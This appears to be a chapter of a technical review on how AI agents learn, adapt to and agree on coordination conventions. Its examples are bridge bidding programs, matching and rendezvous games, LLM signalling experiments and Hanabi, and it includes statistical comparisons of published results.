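A program that wants to identify its partner's convention has to know which differences between partners matter. Two players may both play transfers and still differ in how boldly they bid. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, a short workshop paper, group policies by how well they score together. As before, *J*(*A*, *B*) is the expected score when the partners follow policies *A* and *B*. Any two policies in the same convention must satisfy

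*J*(*A*, *B*) ≥ min( *J*(*A*, *A*), *J*(*B*, *B*) ) − ε,

and any two from different conventions must satisfy

*J*(*A*, *B*) ≤ min( *J*(*A*, *A*), *J*(*B*, *B*) ) − δ.

Here ε is a small loss that partners who follow the same convention may suffer, and δ is the larger loss that separates one convention from another.

We can compare three bidders on the deal with the long hearts. The first plays transfers. The second also plays transfers, but as opener forgets the convention 10% of the time and passes 2♦. The third bids naturally. If each partner opens half the time, their average scores are as follows.

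| | Transfers | Forgetful transfers | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfers** | 110 | 97 | −125 |
| **Forgetful transfers** | 97 | 84 | −125 |
| **Natural** | −125 | −125 | 110 |

The two transfer players score 97 together, more than the forgetful one scores with a copy of itself, so they share a convention even if ε is zero. The natural bidder falls short by 235 points with one of them and 209 with the other, so it counts as using a separate convention for any δ up to 209.

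Lewis's definition refers to what people expect and prefer, whereas this one needs only a table of scores, which a computer can produce for any set of trained agents. But its second condition excludes versatile players, who can play either transfers or natural bids depending on the partner and so do well with both groups. In a longer paper with the same title, published in October 2026, Sriraman and colleagues drop the two margins and let conventions overlap, so an adaptive player can belong to several. The longer paper also changes the training method, adds a third game and compares the agent with more rivals.

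### When to follow and when to lead

The usual way to build an adaptive agent is to train many partners by self-play, each with its own convention, and then train one more agent to play well with all of them. That agent learns to follow its partner's convention well, but Sriraman and colleagues object that it will follow a poor convention even when the partner knows a better one. For example, a person who knows and prefers transfers might start with natural bids because they seem safest with a stranger, and the agent would then bid naturally for the whole session.

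The ConventionPlay method starts with 30 or 40 agents trained by self-play from different random starts. It calculates the cross-play score of every pair, groups agents that do well and badly with the same partners, and treats each group as one convention.

Next it trains limited partners, each of which learns to play with agents from at least two of the conventions but never all of them. In a game with conventions A to E, one partner might learn A and C, and another B, C and D. The final agent then trains with both the fixed partners and the limited ones. It isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it has to judge from the partner's moves, which its network can store.

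The agent gets no reward for testing its partner, but testing can pay. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, the partner's current convention earns 0.5 points a round and a better one earns 1. Following at once gives 10 points. Trying the better convention for four rounds earns nothing during those rounds. If *q* is the chance that the partner can switch, the expected total is

16*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 + 8*q*,

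which is more than 10 when *q* is above 25%. In a game of only eight rounds, the same test would never pay. An agent that expects a long partnership should therefore be readier to propose a change than one that will play a single deal.

Self-play also finds some conventions far more often than others, so a follower may get little practice with the rare ones. Sriraman and colleagues built a version of a matching game in which four conventions were equally valuable but covered one, one, two and six actions. Most self-play runs found the six-action convention. When the follower instead trained equally often with each convention, its score with an evenly mixed set of partners rose by about 40%. A bridge program trained this way would practise with transfers even if few self-taught partners discovered them.

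### Results in three games

In the matching game, two players each choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score when they choose the same one. In the rendezvous game, they move around a plane and have to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object in one of five ways, such as welding or riveting. Only one player can hold the object at a time and changing tools takes several steps, so the other player should be getting the next tool ready.

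The table gives results for the versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of each game's range, and no agent can reach 100 because many partners do not know the best convention. The rival in each cell is the agent that scored highest there, out of seven others.

| Game | Fixed partners: best rival | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best rival | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
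|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Choosing the best rival separately for each cell of the table favours the rivals. The rival that scored 48.1 with adaptive partners in the matching game scored only 29.0 with fixed ones. The adaptive partners in the table were made by the same method as ConventionPlay's training partners, which favours ConventionPlay, but ConventionPlay also led with partners that the researchers programmed by hand. One of these repeats a default action until it sees the only alternative it knows, then switches to that permanently.

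Testing slows coordination and can lower scores when the partner cannot change. With a partner fixed on the worst convention in the matching game, most rival methods adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with fixed partners at 0% to 5%. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best rival scored 81.3.

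These games are much easier to interpret than a bridge auction. They have between five and eight conventions, a number the researchers supplied, and a player soon sees which one the partner has chosen. The partners only have to choose the same option, not infer hidden cards from a signal. Because no people took part, the results show that an agent can learn to lead a program that can follow, but not how a person would react to being led.

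### Separating the game from the partner

An adaptive agent should not have to relearn the whole game for each partner. In bridge, only some hands depend on the pair's agreement. For example, a responder with four points and no long suit passes 1NT whether the pair plays transfers or bids naturally.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built the distinction between rules and conventions into a neural network. Their simplest game has four levers, and two partners score a point if they pull the same good lever. When only one lever is good, the rules settle the choice, but when two are good, the partners need a convention.

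The network has one part for the task, shared by all partners, and a separate part for each partner. With partner *i* in situation *s*, the agent chooses action *a* with probability

π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) ∝ *g*(*a* | *s*) × *pᵢ*(*a* | *z*),

where *g* is the task part, *pᵢ* is the partner part and *z* is a summary of the situation that the task part passes on. Many combinations of the two parts would give the same product, so nothing yet forces the task part to hold only what the rules determine. Shih and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between *g* and the average of the agent's policies across all its training partners.

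If half the partners in situation B choose one good lever and half choose the other, the task part learns to give each a probability of 50% and the useless levers 0%. For a partner who prefers one good lever, the partner part might give that lever 90% and the other 10%, and the product is also 90% and 10%. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task part and starts a new partner part. It immediately makes the right choice in situation A, and in situation B it has a 50% chance of matching on its first try, compared with 25% if it guessed among all four levers.

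The same separation helps when familiar partners start a new task. If situation A changes but B does not, the agent can expect its partner to keep pulling the same lever in B. Shih and colleagues also tested the network on a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, and reported that it adapted quickly to new partners.

Their model assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. This assumption fits bridge poorly, because bridge conventions come in packages. A partner who uses 2♦ to show hearts almost certainly uses 2♥ to show spades, and a program that treated these as unrelated would have to learn each from experience.

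### Conventions formed during play

Partners can also make up a convention while they play. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game. In each round, one player sees whether the blue or the red lever is correct and shows the other a square or a circle. The points are the same as before, so the first player can secure 5 a round, or 50 in total, by revealing the correct lever.

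If the first guess is a coin toss, it scores zero on average, but both players learn from the result what the signal means and can then score 90 in the other nine rounds. Paired with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7, so both usually formed a code. The same models often failed in the single-round game.

Agreement was harder to reach between different models. Hayler and colleagues had five models each write a program that could play either role, then paired the programs.

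| Model that wrote the program | With its own copy | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3 | 64.3 | 37.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | −5.9 |

Only GPT-5.2's programs averaged more than the safe 50 when paired with other models' programs. Gemini's programs always understood each other but lost points on average with other models' programs. The standard errors are large, up to 29 points in the last column, so the exact ranking is unreliable. The overall drop, from 96 with a copy to 25 with another model's program, is much clearer.

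Many of the programs had a built-in code, often based on alphabetical order, although they could have learned one from the first few results. A harder version of the game made such codes useless by scrambling the link between the button a player pressed and the signal the partner saw. Programs' scores with copies of themselves fell to 73, but scores between different models' programs rose to 51. The rise is a little under two standard errors, so it may be chance, but it could also be because the scrambling forced programs to watch their partners.

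Telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions had the opposite effect here to the one in the single-round game. With that instruction, Grok and GPT-5.2 revealed the lever every time and scored exactly 50, giving up more than 30 points each. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would also miss the chance, because it ignores any meaning a signal has acquired during the game, but they still prefer this failure to a confident misunderstanding.

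The models also played a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. One common failure came from the Good Touch Principle, a human convention of only giving hints about cards that will eventually be played. The model receiving the hint assumed its partner was following the principle when it was not. Both models could probably have described the convention, but they had no way to ask each other whether they were using it.

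### Agreeing before play

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that people usually agree on a convention by talking, and that an AI partner should let them do so. Their method trains an agent to follow a convention that a person describes in a sentence.

One example is a game with five numbered balls, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice can see the values. She says a number from one to five, and Bob, who cannot see them, either picks a ball or ends the game. After Bob picks a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1. People would expect Bob to take the ball whose number Alice says, and to stop when she repeats a number. But there are 120 ways to match the five numbers she can say to the five balls, and ordinary self-play may settle on any of them.

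Hu and Sadigh gave a language model the instruction "Select the same number as Alice", along with a description such as "Alice said 1". The model's probabilities for Bob's possible moves then guided his training. In the version based on Q-learning, Bob chooses the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ log *p*(*a*),

where *Q* is the learned value of the action, *p* is the language model's probability for it and λ sets how much the instruction counts. This resembles the human anchor in Diplomacy, except that the anchor comes from a sentence and needs no recorded games.

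When two codes are equally good, their *Q* values are the same, so even a small λ is enough to decide between them, and following the instruction doesn't lower the score. The instruction also doesn't have to cover the whole game. It doesn't specify when Bob should stop, and a language model with about six billion parameters could not infer this, but Bob learned it from the rewards.

In Hanabi, the language model answered a yes-or-no question about whether each move fitted the instruction. Different instructions produced agents that were about equally strong but different in style. People did better with an agent when they knew which instruction it had followed.

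The instruction must be set before training starts and can't change during training, so a person playing with a trained agent can't ask it to switch to transfers. A designer could work around this by training one agent for each popular system and loading the one the partner names.

Another option is to add human conventions to the agent's list of moves. A Hanabi agent could have a move called "start a finesse", which a short program would turn into the right hint, and another called "answer a finesse". The agent would still have to learn when a finesse is worth playing, but the meaning of the move would be fixed, so agents trained separately from the same list would interpret it the same way. However, someone has to write the list by hand, and an agent could not use it to discover a better convention.

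For bridge, the obvious instruction is the convention card, which summarizes a pair's agreements and which opponents are also entitled to see. None of these experiments had a language model read such a card and bid by it. That would be a much harder test than the ball game, because a card contains many agreements and leaves out many of their exceptions. But it would be easy to set up. A researcher could change one line of the card, from transfers to natural responses, and check whether the program changed its reply to a 2♦ bid and kept the rest of its bidding the same.

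The main advantage of agreeing on a system in advance is speed. If two bridge players had only 20 yes-or-no questions to settle, there would be over a million possible systems, and they would settle one or two questions per auction at most. Agreeing to play Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC) would settle all 20 at once.

### Misreading a partner

An agent that learns from its partner's behaviour can learn the wrong thing from a mistake. Suppose a program is 90% sure that its partner is the forgetful transfer player from the table above and gives natural bidding the other 10%. It bids 2♦ to show hearts and the partner passes. A natural bidder would always pass, and the forgetful player does so 10% of the time, so the probability that the partner plays transfers falls to

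0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 47%.

At that level, the program should bid hearts naturally next time. If the partner does play transfers, this scores −100, while another transfer would have averaged 84. A human partner would apologise for forgetting, and the two would carry on as before. The program could avoid the error by asking or by waiting for a second piece of evidence, but waiting loses points whenever the partner does bid naturally.

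Two adaptive partners can also interfere with each other. Hu and Sadigh warn that a person may change their own play while the agent is still identifying it. Sriraman and colleagues tested a version of Task-Relay where all conventions were equally good, and found that one K-level agent scored 87.6 with fixed partners but only 8.6 with adaptive ones. In the adaptive pairs, each player kept making noncommittal moves while waiting for the other to choose a convention.

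The language models had similar trouble in a game where two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. When Grok was told to avoid arbitrary roles, its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because neither player would go first.

ConventionPlay is meant to break such deadlocks by leading, but it may not do any better when both agents try to lead. In the workshop version of the matching game with unequal conventions, two copies of the agent reached 60% of the achievable score, while two copies of a K-level agent reached 92%. This may be because the final ConventionPlay agent never trains with a partner like itself.

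In the transfer example, two partners who both adapt could keep misunderstanding each other indefinitely. After a misunderstanding, the transfer player switches to natural bids to match their partner, the natural bidder switches to transfers for the same reason, and they misunderstand each other again. If each switched with a probability of one half, they would have an even chance of agreeing on the next such deal and would average only one more misunderstanding. A rule that the opener's convention always prevails would end the problem immediately, but both players would need to know the rule beforehand.

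## Whether invented bidding systems score more

Partners who can agree on any bidding system before play will presumably want the highest-scoring one. Yeh and Lin expected programs to find better systems than people have, because people must keep their rules simple enough to remember. Two copies of a program always share a system, so researchers can test this expectation without a human partner.

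Bidding programs are usually tested in a match against WBridge5. Two of the programs tested this way learned without human data: the 2019 bidder by Gong, Jiang and Tian, and the 2020 bidder that Tian and colleagues trained with Joint Policy Search. Four others began with imitation. The bidder that Lockhart and colleagues built imitated WBridge5's SAYC bidding, as did the one in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024). *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) used the games of human experts. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a new kind of search.

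| Bidder | Starting point | Search during play | IMPs per deal | Standard error | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Human expert games | No | +0.25 | 0.6–0.9 (est.) | 64 |
| Gong, Jiang and Tian | No human data | No | +0.41 | 0.27 (doubtful) | 64 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, network only | WBridge5 playing SAYC | No | +0.57 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Tian and colleagues | No human data | No | +0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
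| Lockhart and colleagues, with search | WBridge5 playing SAYC | Yes | +0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Supervised learning | Yes | +0.98 | 0.05–0.07 (est.) | 10,000 |
| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5 playing SAYC | No | +1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

The standard errors marked "est." are estimated from how much results varied from deal to deal in the other matches. For scale, Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal.

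The three highest-scoring bidders began with imitation, contrary to what one would expect from Yeh and Lin's argument. But the lowest-scoring bidder also began with imitation. Without search during play, Lockhart and colleagues' bidder did no better than Tian and colleagues' self-taught one. Search added 0.28 IMPs per deal, and neither self-taught bidder used it.

Yeh and Lin's own bidder is not in the table because it learned with opponents who always passed. In a full auction, it lost to an early version of Tian and colleagues' bidder by 2.99 IMPs per deal.

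### Learning from expert games

Rong and colleagues collected about a million games from 20 years of expert tournaments and trained two networks on them. The estimation network takes the player's cards, the vulnerability and the auction so far, and estimates the probability that partner holds each of the 52 cards. The bidding network takes the same inputs plus those probabilities and selects a call.

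They did not estimate the opponents' cards, because an experiment suggested these matter much less than partner's. They fixed one player's hand, dealt partner's cards in 1,000 different ways, and used double-dummy results to find how many tricks the pair would take in each contract. The standard deviation of that number was above 1.5 tricks in about 90% of cases. When they fixed both partners' hands and redealt only the opponents' cards, it was usually below one trick.

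After imitation training, the networks played two million random deals against earlier versions of themselves. This training made calls that led to good scores more likely. The final pair of networks beat the imitation-only pair by 2.3 IMPs per deal. Its margin over a bidding network that had self-play training but no card estimates was 1.1 IMPs per deal.

The gain from self-play may be large partly because the expert records mix many partnerships' systems, while self-play lets both partners settle on one. Estimating partner's cards, which helped this bidder, had little effect on Tian and colleagues' bidder, and Lockhart and colleagues found that training their network to predict partner's hand did not help.

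### A simple recipe with the highest score

Kita and colleagues used neither search nor card estimates. Their network has the same hidden layers as the one Lockhart and colleagues used, and it learned from the same million SAYC deals. After imitation alone, Lockhart and colleagues' network lost to WBridge5 by 0.11 IMPs per deal, so most of Kita and colleagues' +1.24 probably came from the self-play that followed.

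For this stage they used *Proximal Policy Optimization*, which limits how far a policy can move in one round of training. Let *A* be how much better a call turned out than the network predicted, and let *r* be the call's new probability divided by its old one. The method maximises the average of

min( *rA*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* ),

where clip replaces any *r* below 0.8 with 0.8 and any *r* above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a call had a probability of 10% and turned out better than predicted. The network gains by raising the probability to 12%, but gains nothing more in that round by going further. Over many rounds, the probability can still rise a long way.

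The program chose its opponents by *fictitious self-play*, picking them at random from all the versions saved so far. In ordinary self-play, a bidder can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. Kita and colleagues tested this by making saved versions play each other. Later versions sometimes struggled against earlier ones after ordinary self-play, but consistently beat them after fictitious self-play.

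Their published settings imply about 2.6 billion steps of self-play. Lockhart and colleagues' self-partnered bidder learned from about 170 million observations, but each took much more computation to produce because the program searched before choosing its call. The difference between +0.85 and +1.24 may therefore be due more to training than to the bidding systems.

### Search with a belief network

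Lockhart and colleagues' search uses random deals that fit the auction so far, and few deals fit a long auction. If one in 1,000 fits, the program's limit of 100,000 deals yields about 100 usable ones.

Qiu and colleagues use a belief network to predict the other players' cards and a policy network to evaluate the candidate calls. A network that has learned which hands go with which auctions can focus on plausible deals, so it should search fewer unlikely ones. Their agent first learned from examples and then improved by self-play. They trained it on a single machine, and they report that earlier training used thousands of virtual machines.

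Its lead over Lockhart and colleagues' bidder is 0.13 IMPs per deal. If both standard errors are about 0.05, this is a little under two standard errors of the difference. Both bidders began with imitation and used search, so the comparison provides no evidence about invented systems.

### The same training without a human start

Kita and colleagues also trained a bidder without imitation, using twice as many steps and a learning rate ten times higher, which worked better when training from scratch. It could not beat WBridge5. Among the studies in the table, this is the best evidence that starting from human bidding helps, because the network, training method and opponent were otherwise the same.

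It also conflicts with Gong, Jiang and Tian's claim to have beaten WBridge5 without human data. Kita and colleagues tried many settings but could not reproduce that result, and they left the discrepancy for later research.

Tian and colleagues' +0.63 is harder to dismiss, because it comes from 1,000 deals and is almost three standard errors above zero. Their method differed from Kita and colleagues' in two ways that might explain the result. It sometimes changed both partners' calls together, and it rewarded the difference in IMPs between two tables, while Kita and colleagues rewarded the raw score on one deal. A raw score depends heavily on the cards, so it is a noisier measure of whether a call was good. Nobody has tested which difference matters, but the failure from scratch may have been specific to one training method.

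A more recent attempt did much worse. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model write search programs for many different games. In bridge, they combined these programs either with a small network trained by reinforcement learning or with bidding rules that the language model wrote from the rules of the game. The network version lost to WBridge5 by an average of more than 1,200 points per deal, and the version with written rules lost by about 2,000. With one of the five sets of rules, the program kept raising the bidding to 13-trick contracts that it could not make.

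These scores are in raw points, so they do not belong in the table. Li and colleagues also wanted methods that work across games rather than the best bridge bidder. Their results still show that a program can search competently and bid badly if it starts from a poor bidding policy.

### Whether the bidders kept the human system

A bidder that starts with SAYC can move away from it during self-play. If Kita and colleagues' bidder did, the highest score in the table came from a partly invented system.

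Some details of the training suggest that the bidder stayed fairly close to SAYC. The learning rate during self-play was only a hundredth of the rate during imitation, and the method limited how much the network changed in each round. But self-play ran for 10,000 rounds, the partner was always the current network, and nothing penalised departures from SAYC. Kita and colleagues did not test the bidder as a partner for WBridge5 or publish a table of its openings. Their code and trained models are public, so anyone could pair the bidder with WBridge5 set to SAYC and test whether each interprets the other's bids correctly.

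Rong and colleagues describe self-play as a way for their system to learn its own rules. They planned to translate those rules into a convention for playing with people, so they evidently did not expect people to understand the rules untranslated.

Only Lockhart and colleagues measured compatibility, and their self-partnered bidder was still a good partner for WBridge5. As a team, it outscored their compatible bidder by about four standard errors of the difference. It had more rounds of training, but the researchers stopped training each bidder only when its progress seemed to be levelling off. This is the strongest evidence that freedom from human conventions gains points, although the bidder made little use of that freedom. The published results therefore support improving on a human system more than starting without one.

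### How many deals a match needs

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number. Lockhart and colleagues' standard error of 0.05 over 10,000 deals implies a standard deviation of

0.05 × √10,000 = 5 IMPs per deal.

The same calculation gives about 6 for Kita and colleagues' match and 7 for Tian and colleagues'. One deal often swings by several IMPs, which makes an average advantage of 0.1 very hard to see. For it to equal two standard errors, with a standard deviation of 5, the number of deals must be

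(2 × 5 / 0.1)² = 10,000.

Even then, a bidder whose true advantage is 0.1 would reach that threshold only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 20,000 deals.

Rong and colleagues played only 64 deals because they had to enter each one by hand. The standard error over 64 deals would be between 0.6 and 0.9, so their score of +0.25 is compatible with a bidder clearly worse than WBridge5.

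Gong, Jiang and Tian's match also had 64 deals, but Lockhart and colleagues and Kita and colleagues both list its standard error as 0.27, which would be normal for a match of roughly 340 to 670 deals. With 64 deals, it would imply a standard deviation of only 2.2 IMPs, less than half that of any of the larger matches. The bidder would have had to get nearly the same result as WBridge5 on most deals, which is unlikely for a system learned from scratch. The number may measure something else, such as variation between repeated tests, and it should not count as the uncertainty from 64 deals.

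The larger matches separate some of the bidders, but not by much. Kita and colleagues' bidder is 0.61 IMPs ahead of Tian and colleagues', and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.19² + 0.22²) = 0.29.

The lead is therefore about two standard errors. Lockhart and colleagues' bidder with search leads Tian and colleagues' by only one standard error. These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. Another run of the same method could produce a different system with a different score.

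Tian and colleagues state that their average of +0.63 gives a 99.8% chance of winning a standard match, but that figure is the chance of coming out ahead over 1,000 deals. With the same average and spread, the chance over 64 deals would be about 77%.

### What a win over WBridge5 measures

WBridge5 interprets its opponents' bids by a human system, and it had no information in any of these matches about what the learned bids meant. Suppose a WBridge5 player has 14 points and the opponent on its right opens 1♥. If this shows at least 12 points, as in SAYC, the other two players share at most 14 of the deck's 40 points, so partner has at most seven on average. But Tian and colleagues' bidder sometimes opens 1♥ with five points. In that case partner has 10.5 on average, and WBridge5 may stay out of the auction when its side could make a game.

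Lockhart and colleagues note that gaining points this way would be illegal in real bridge, where players must disclose their conventions. They argue that their own bidders gained less from it because they stayed close to human bidding. This flaw should favour invented systems, so the self-taught bidders' lower scores are more striking.

A self-taught bidder also misreads WBridge5's bids. Tian and colleagues trained their bidder only through self-play, so it would read a 2♣ opening that shows a very strong hand as an ordinary hand with clubs. But Lockhart and colleagues trained theirs to beat a model of WBridge5. Nobody has measured which side loses more from these misreadings.

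Training against one opponent's style can also teach a bidder to exploit that opponent's particular mistakes. Lockhart and colleagues partly ruled this out with the deals where one side never bid. Kita and colleagues point out that their bidder learned from WBridge5 playing SAYC but faced WBridge5 playing its own system in the match, so it was not just beating a copy of the program it had imitated.

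They also question whether WBridge5 is still strong enough to be the standard, since every learned bidder in the table beat it.

All of these bidders trained on double-dummy results, while WBridge5 bids for real card play. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. Rong and colleagues compared the double-dummy result with the tricks declarer actually took in their expert games, and found that the two were equal 55% of the time and within one trick more than 90% of the time. This suggests that double-dummy results are close to real play on average, but one trick can decide whether a contract makes. In 4♥, it can turn a score of 420 into −50, a difference of 10 IMPs.

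The expert who partnered Lockhart and colleagues' compatible bidder thought that little, if any, of its improvement came from double-dummy scoring. But that bidder played SAYC, and double-dummy scoring may account for more of the improvement in an invented system that describes hands in more detail.

The matches also differed in vulnerability. In Lockhart and colleagues' match, neither side was ever vulnerable, while they say earlier researchers used all four combinations. If one pair bids 4♥, another stops in 2♥, and both take ten tricks, the first pair scores 250 points more (6 IMPs) when not vulnerable and 450 points more (10 IMPs) when vulnerable. Lockhart and colleagues therefore think their choice reduced their scores. It may also explain why results varied less in their match than in the others. If mixed vulnerability would have raised their +0.85 by a fifth, Kita and colleagues' lead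 would shrink from 0.39 to 0.22, which is about one standard error.

### A match that would decide it

A fairer test would have the bidders play each other. A direct match needs 10,000 deals to detect an advantage of 0.1 IMPs at two standard errors. If each bidder played WBridge5 on separate deals instead, each would need 20,000, because the difference between their scores would include the uncertainty of both results. A better score against WBridge5 also does not guarantee a win in a direct match.

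The test should compare three bidders with the same network, training method and amount of computation. The first would train with a fixed SAYC partner so that it keeps to SAYC. The second would start from SAYC, then train with a copy of itself and be free to change the system. The third would start from random play. If one bidder can search during the match, all three should be able to.

Before the match, each bidder would need to learn what its opponents' calls mean. If the bidders are programs, the organisers could give each one its opponents' networks, so that it could calculate which hands fit any auction. Each bidder should also train against both of the others with its own system held fixed. Otherwise, a bidder that had seen more of its opponents' bidding would have an advantage unrelated to its own system.

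The deals should cover all four vulnerabilities. A card-playing program that knows both systems should play out the contract on some of the deals, so that a pair's score reflects any harm from what its bidding reveals to the defenders.

Playing enough deals would be easy. Kita and colleagues' 1,000 deals took a day because WBridge5 runs through a screen interface and also plays the cards. Learned bidders don't need the interface or the card play, and the double-dummy results that Kita and colleagues used include 100,000 deals reserved for testing. Training would take most of the effort, because each method would need several runs from different random starts. The bidder that starts from random play would probably need the most runs, since separate runs can settle on entirely different systems.

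## How people fare with partners that do not share their conventions

The matches in the previous section were all between programs, and the bridge test with a human partner involved only one expert and 32 deals. Hanabi offers much more evidence, because people have played thousands of recorded games with each other and with programs. Its rules also make it possible to calculate how risky each play would have been if hints had only their literal meaning.

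### Scores and preferences

*The Convention Gap* credits *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) with showing that agents trained by self-play do badly with people in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent to score well with a network that imitated people, much as Lockhart and colleagues later did in bridge. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presented Fictitious Co-Play, a method that uses no human games. It trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier versions of each, so that the agent meets many kinds of partner. In later Hanabi tests with programs standing in for people, training with an imitation network worked much better, scoring 19.41 points to Fictitious Co-Play's 14.01.

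Hu and colleagues compared Other-Play with self-play in preliminary tests with human Hanabi players. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent, so relabelling the colours during training seems to help human partners as well as other agents. But the Other-Play agent had also learned to predict its own cards, which may explain some of the difference. Its score with people was well below the 22.07 points that such agents averaged in cross-play.

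Averages from different Hanabi studies can be hard to compare. Under the official rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but some researchers count the points scored up to then. In the 2,040 games between people and AI partners that *The Convention Gap* covers, the average score is 7.2 under the official rules and 12.1 if those points count.

People may also prefer one partner to another that scores just as well. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, found that people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones, although the scores were similar. Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024), in *More than Task Performance*, had eight people play with a rule-based agent and with a learned agent designed for zero-shot coordination. *The Convention Gap* reports that the rule-based agent averaged 3.58 for cooperativity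 and 3.13 for similarity to the person's own playing style, while the learned agent averaged 2.43 and 1.81. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the result agrees with Siu and colleagues' finding.

Liang, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams*, asked people whether they thought their Hanabi partner was human. Of those who played with an agent that accounted for what they would infer from a hint, 41% said yes, compared with 24% of those who played with a baseline agent that chose its hints by a measure of uncertainty.

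### The convention gap

A low score does not show where partners misunderstood each other. *The Convention Gap* proposes a measure that looks at each card a player puts down and compares how often such plays fail with how often they would fail if hints carried only their literal content:

convention gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p̂ᵢ* − (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of cards played. For play *i*, *p̂ᵢ* is the probability that it fails, given the cards in view and the literal content of the hints, and *yᵢ* is 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't. A positive gap means plays failed less often than expected from the literal content.

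Suppose hints have narrowed one of your cards to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue 3, so the card is safe to play if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. You can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in your partner's hand and the discard pile. The pack has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4, and one of each 5, so the hidden copies are as follows.

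| Possible card | Hidden copies | Safe to play |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight hidden copies would fail, so *p̂* is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 such plays and ten failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points. The example assumes that you drew your other cards after these hints. Otherwise, what you knew about those cards would change the odds for this one. The full calculation accounts for this.

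The researchers applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The human pairs played on hanab.live, a public website. The games between people and AI partners come from an experiment with 228 participants in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017). The researchers themselves simulated the games between AI pairs, using seven rule-based agents.

| Who played the card | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
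|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The gap for AI pairs is close to zero partly because these agents are cautious. In 82% of their plays, the literal content alone guaranteed the card was safe, so the gap on those plays had to be zero. On the remaining plays, the gap was −3.5 points, compared with +45.2 for human pairs.

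The difference between human and AI partners is largest for cards that no hint has pointed out. When people played such a card with a human partner, the literal content of the hints predicted a failure rate of 68.5%, but only 22.3% of the plays failed. With an AI partner, the predicted rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. Some of this difference may reflect who was playing, because the two groups came from different places and experienced players on hanab.live know conventions for these plays.

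### Three AI partners with different hints

Eger and colleagues assigned one of three agents at random to each game, which allows a fairer comparison. The agent called Outer points out something its partner does not yet know, starting with playable cards. Intentional predicts what the person will do after each possible hint and chooses the hint that best produces the actions it aims for. Full chooses hints the same way but also treats the person's hints as instructions, so it plays a hinted card if that card might be playable.

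The table shows how people's own plays turned out with each partner. The last column shows how often, on the same turns, they would have failed if they had played the card with the lowest literal chance of failure. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Failures with the literally safest card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 15.6% |
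| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 22.5% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 23.0% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 35.8% |

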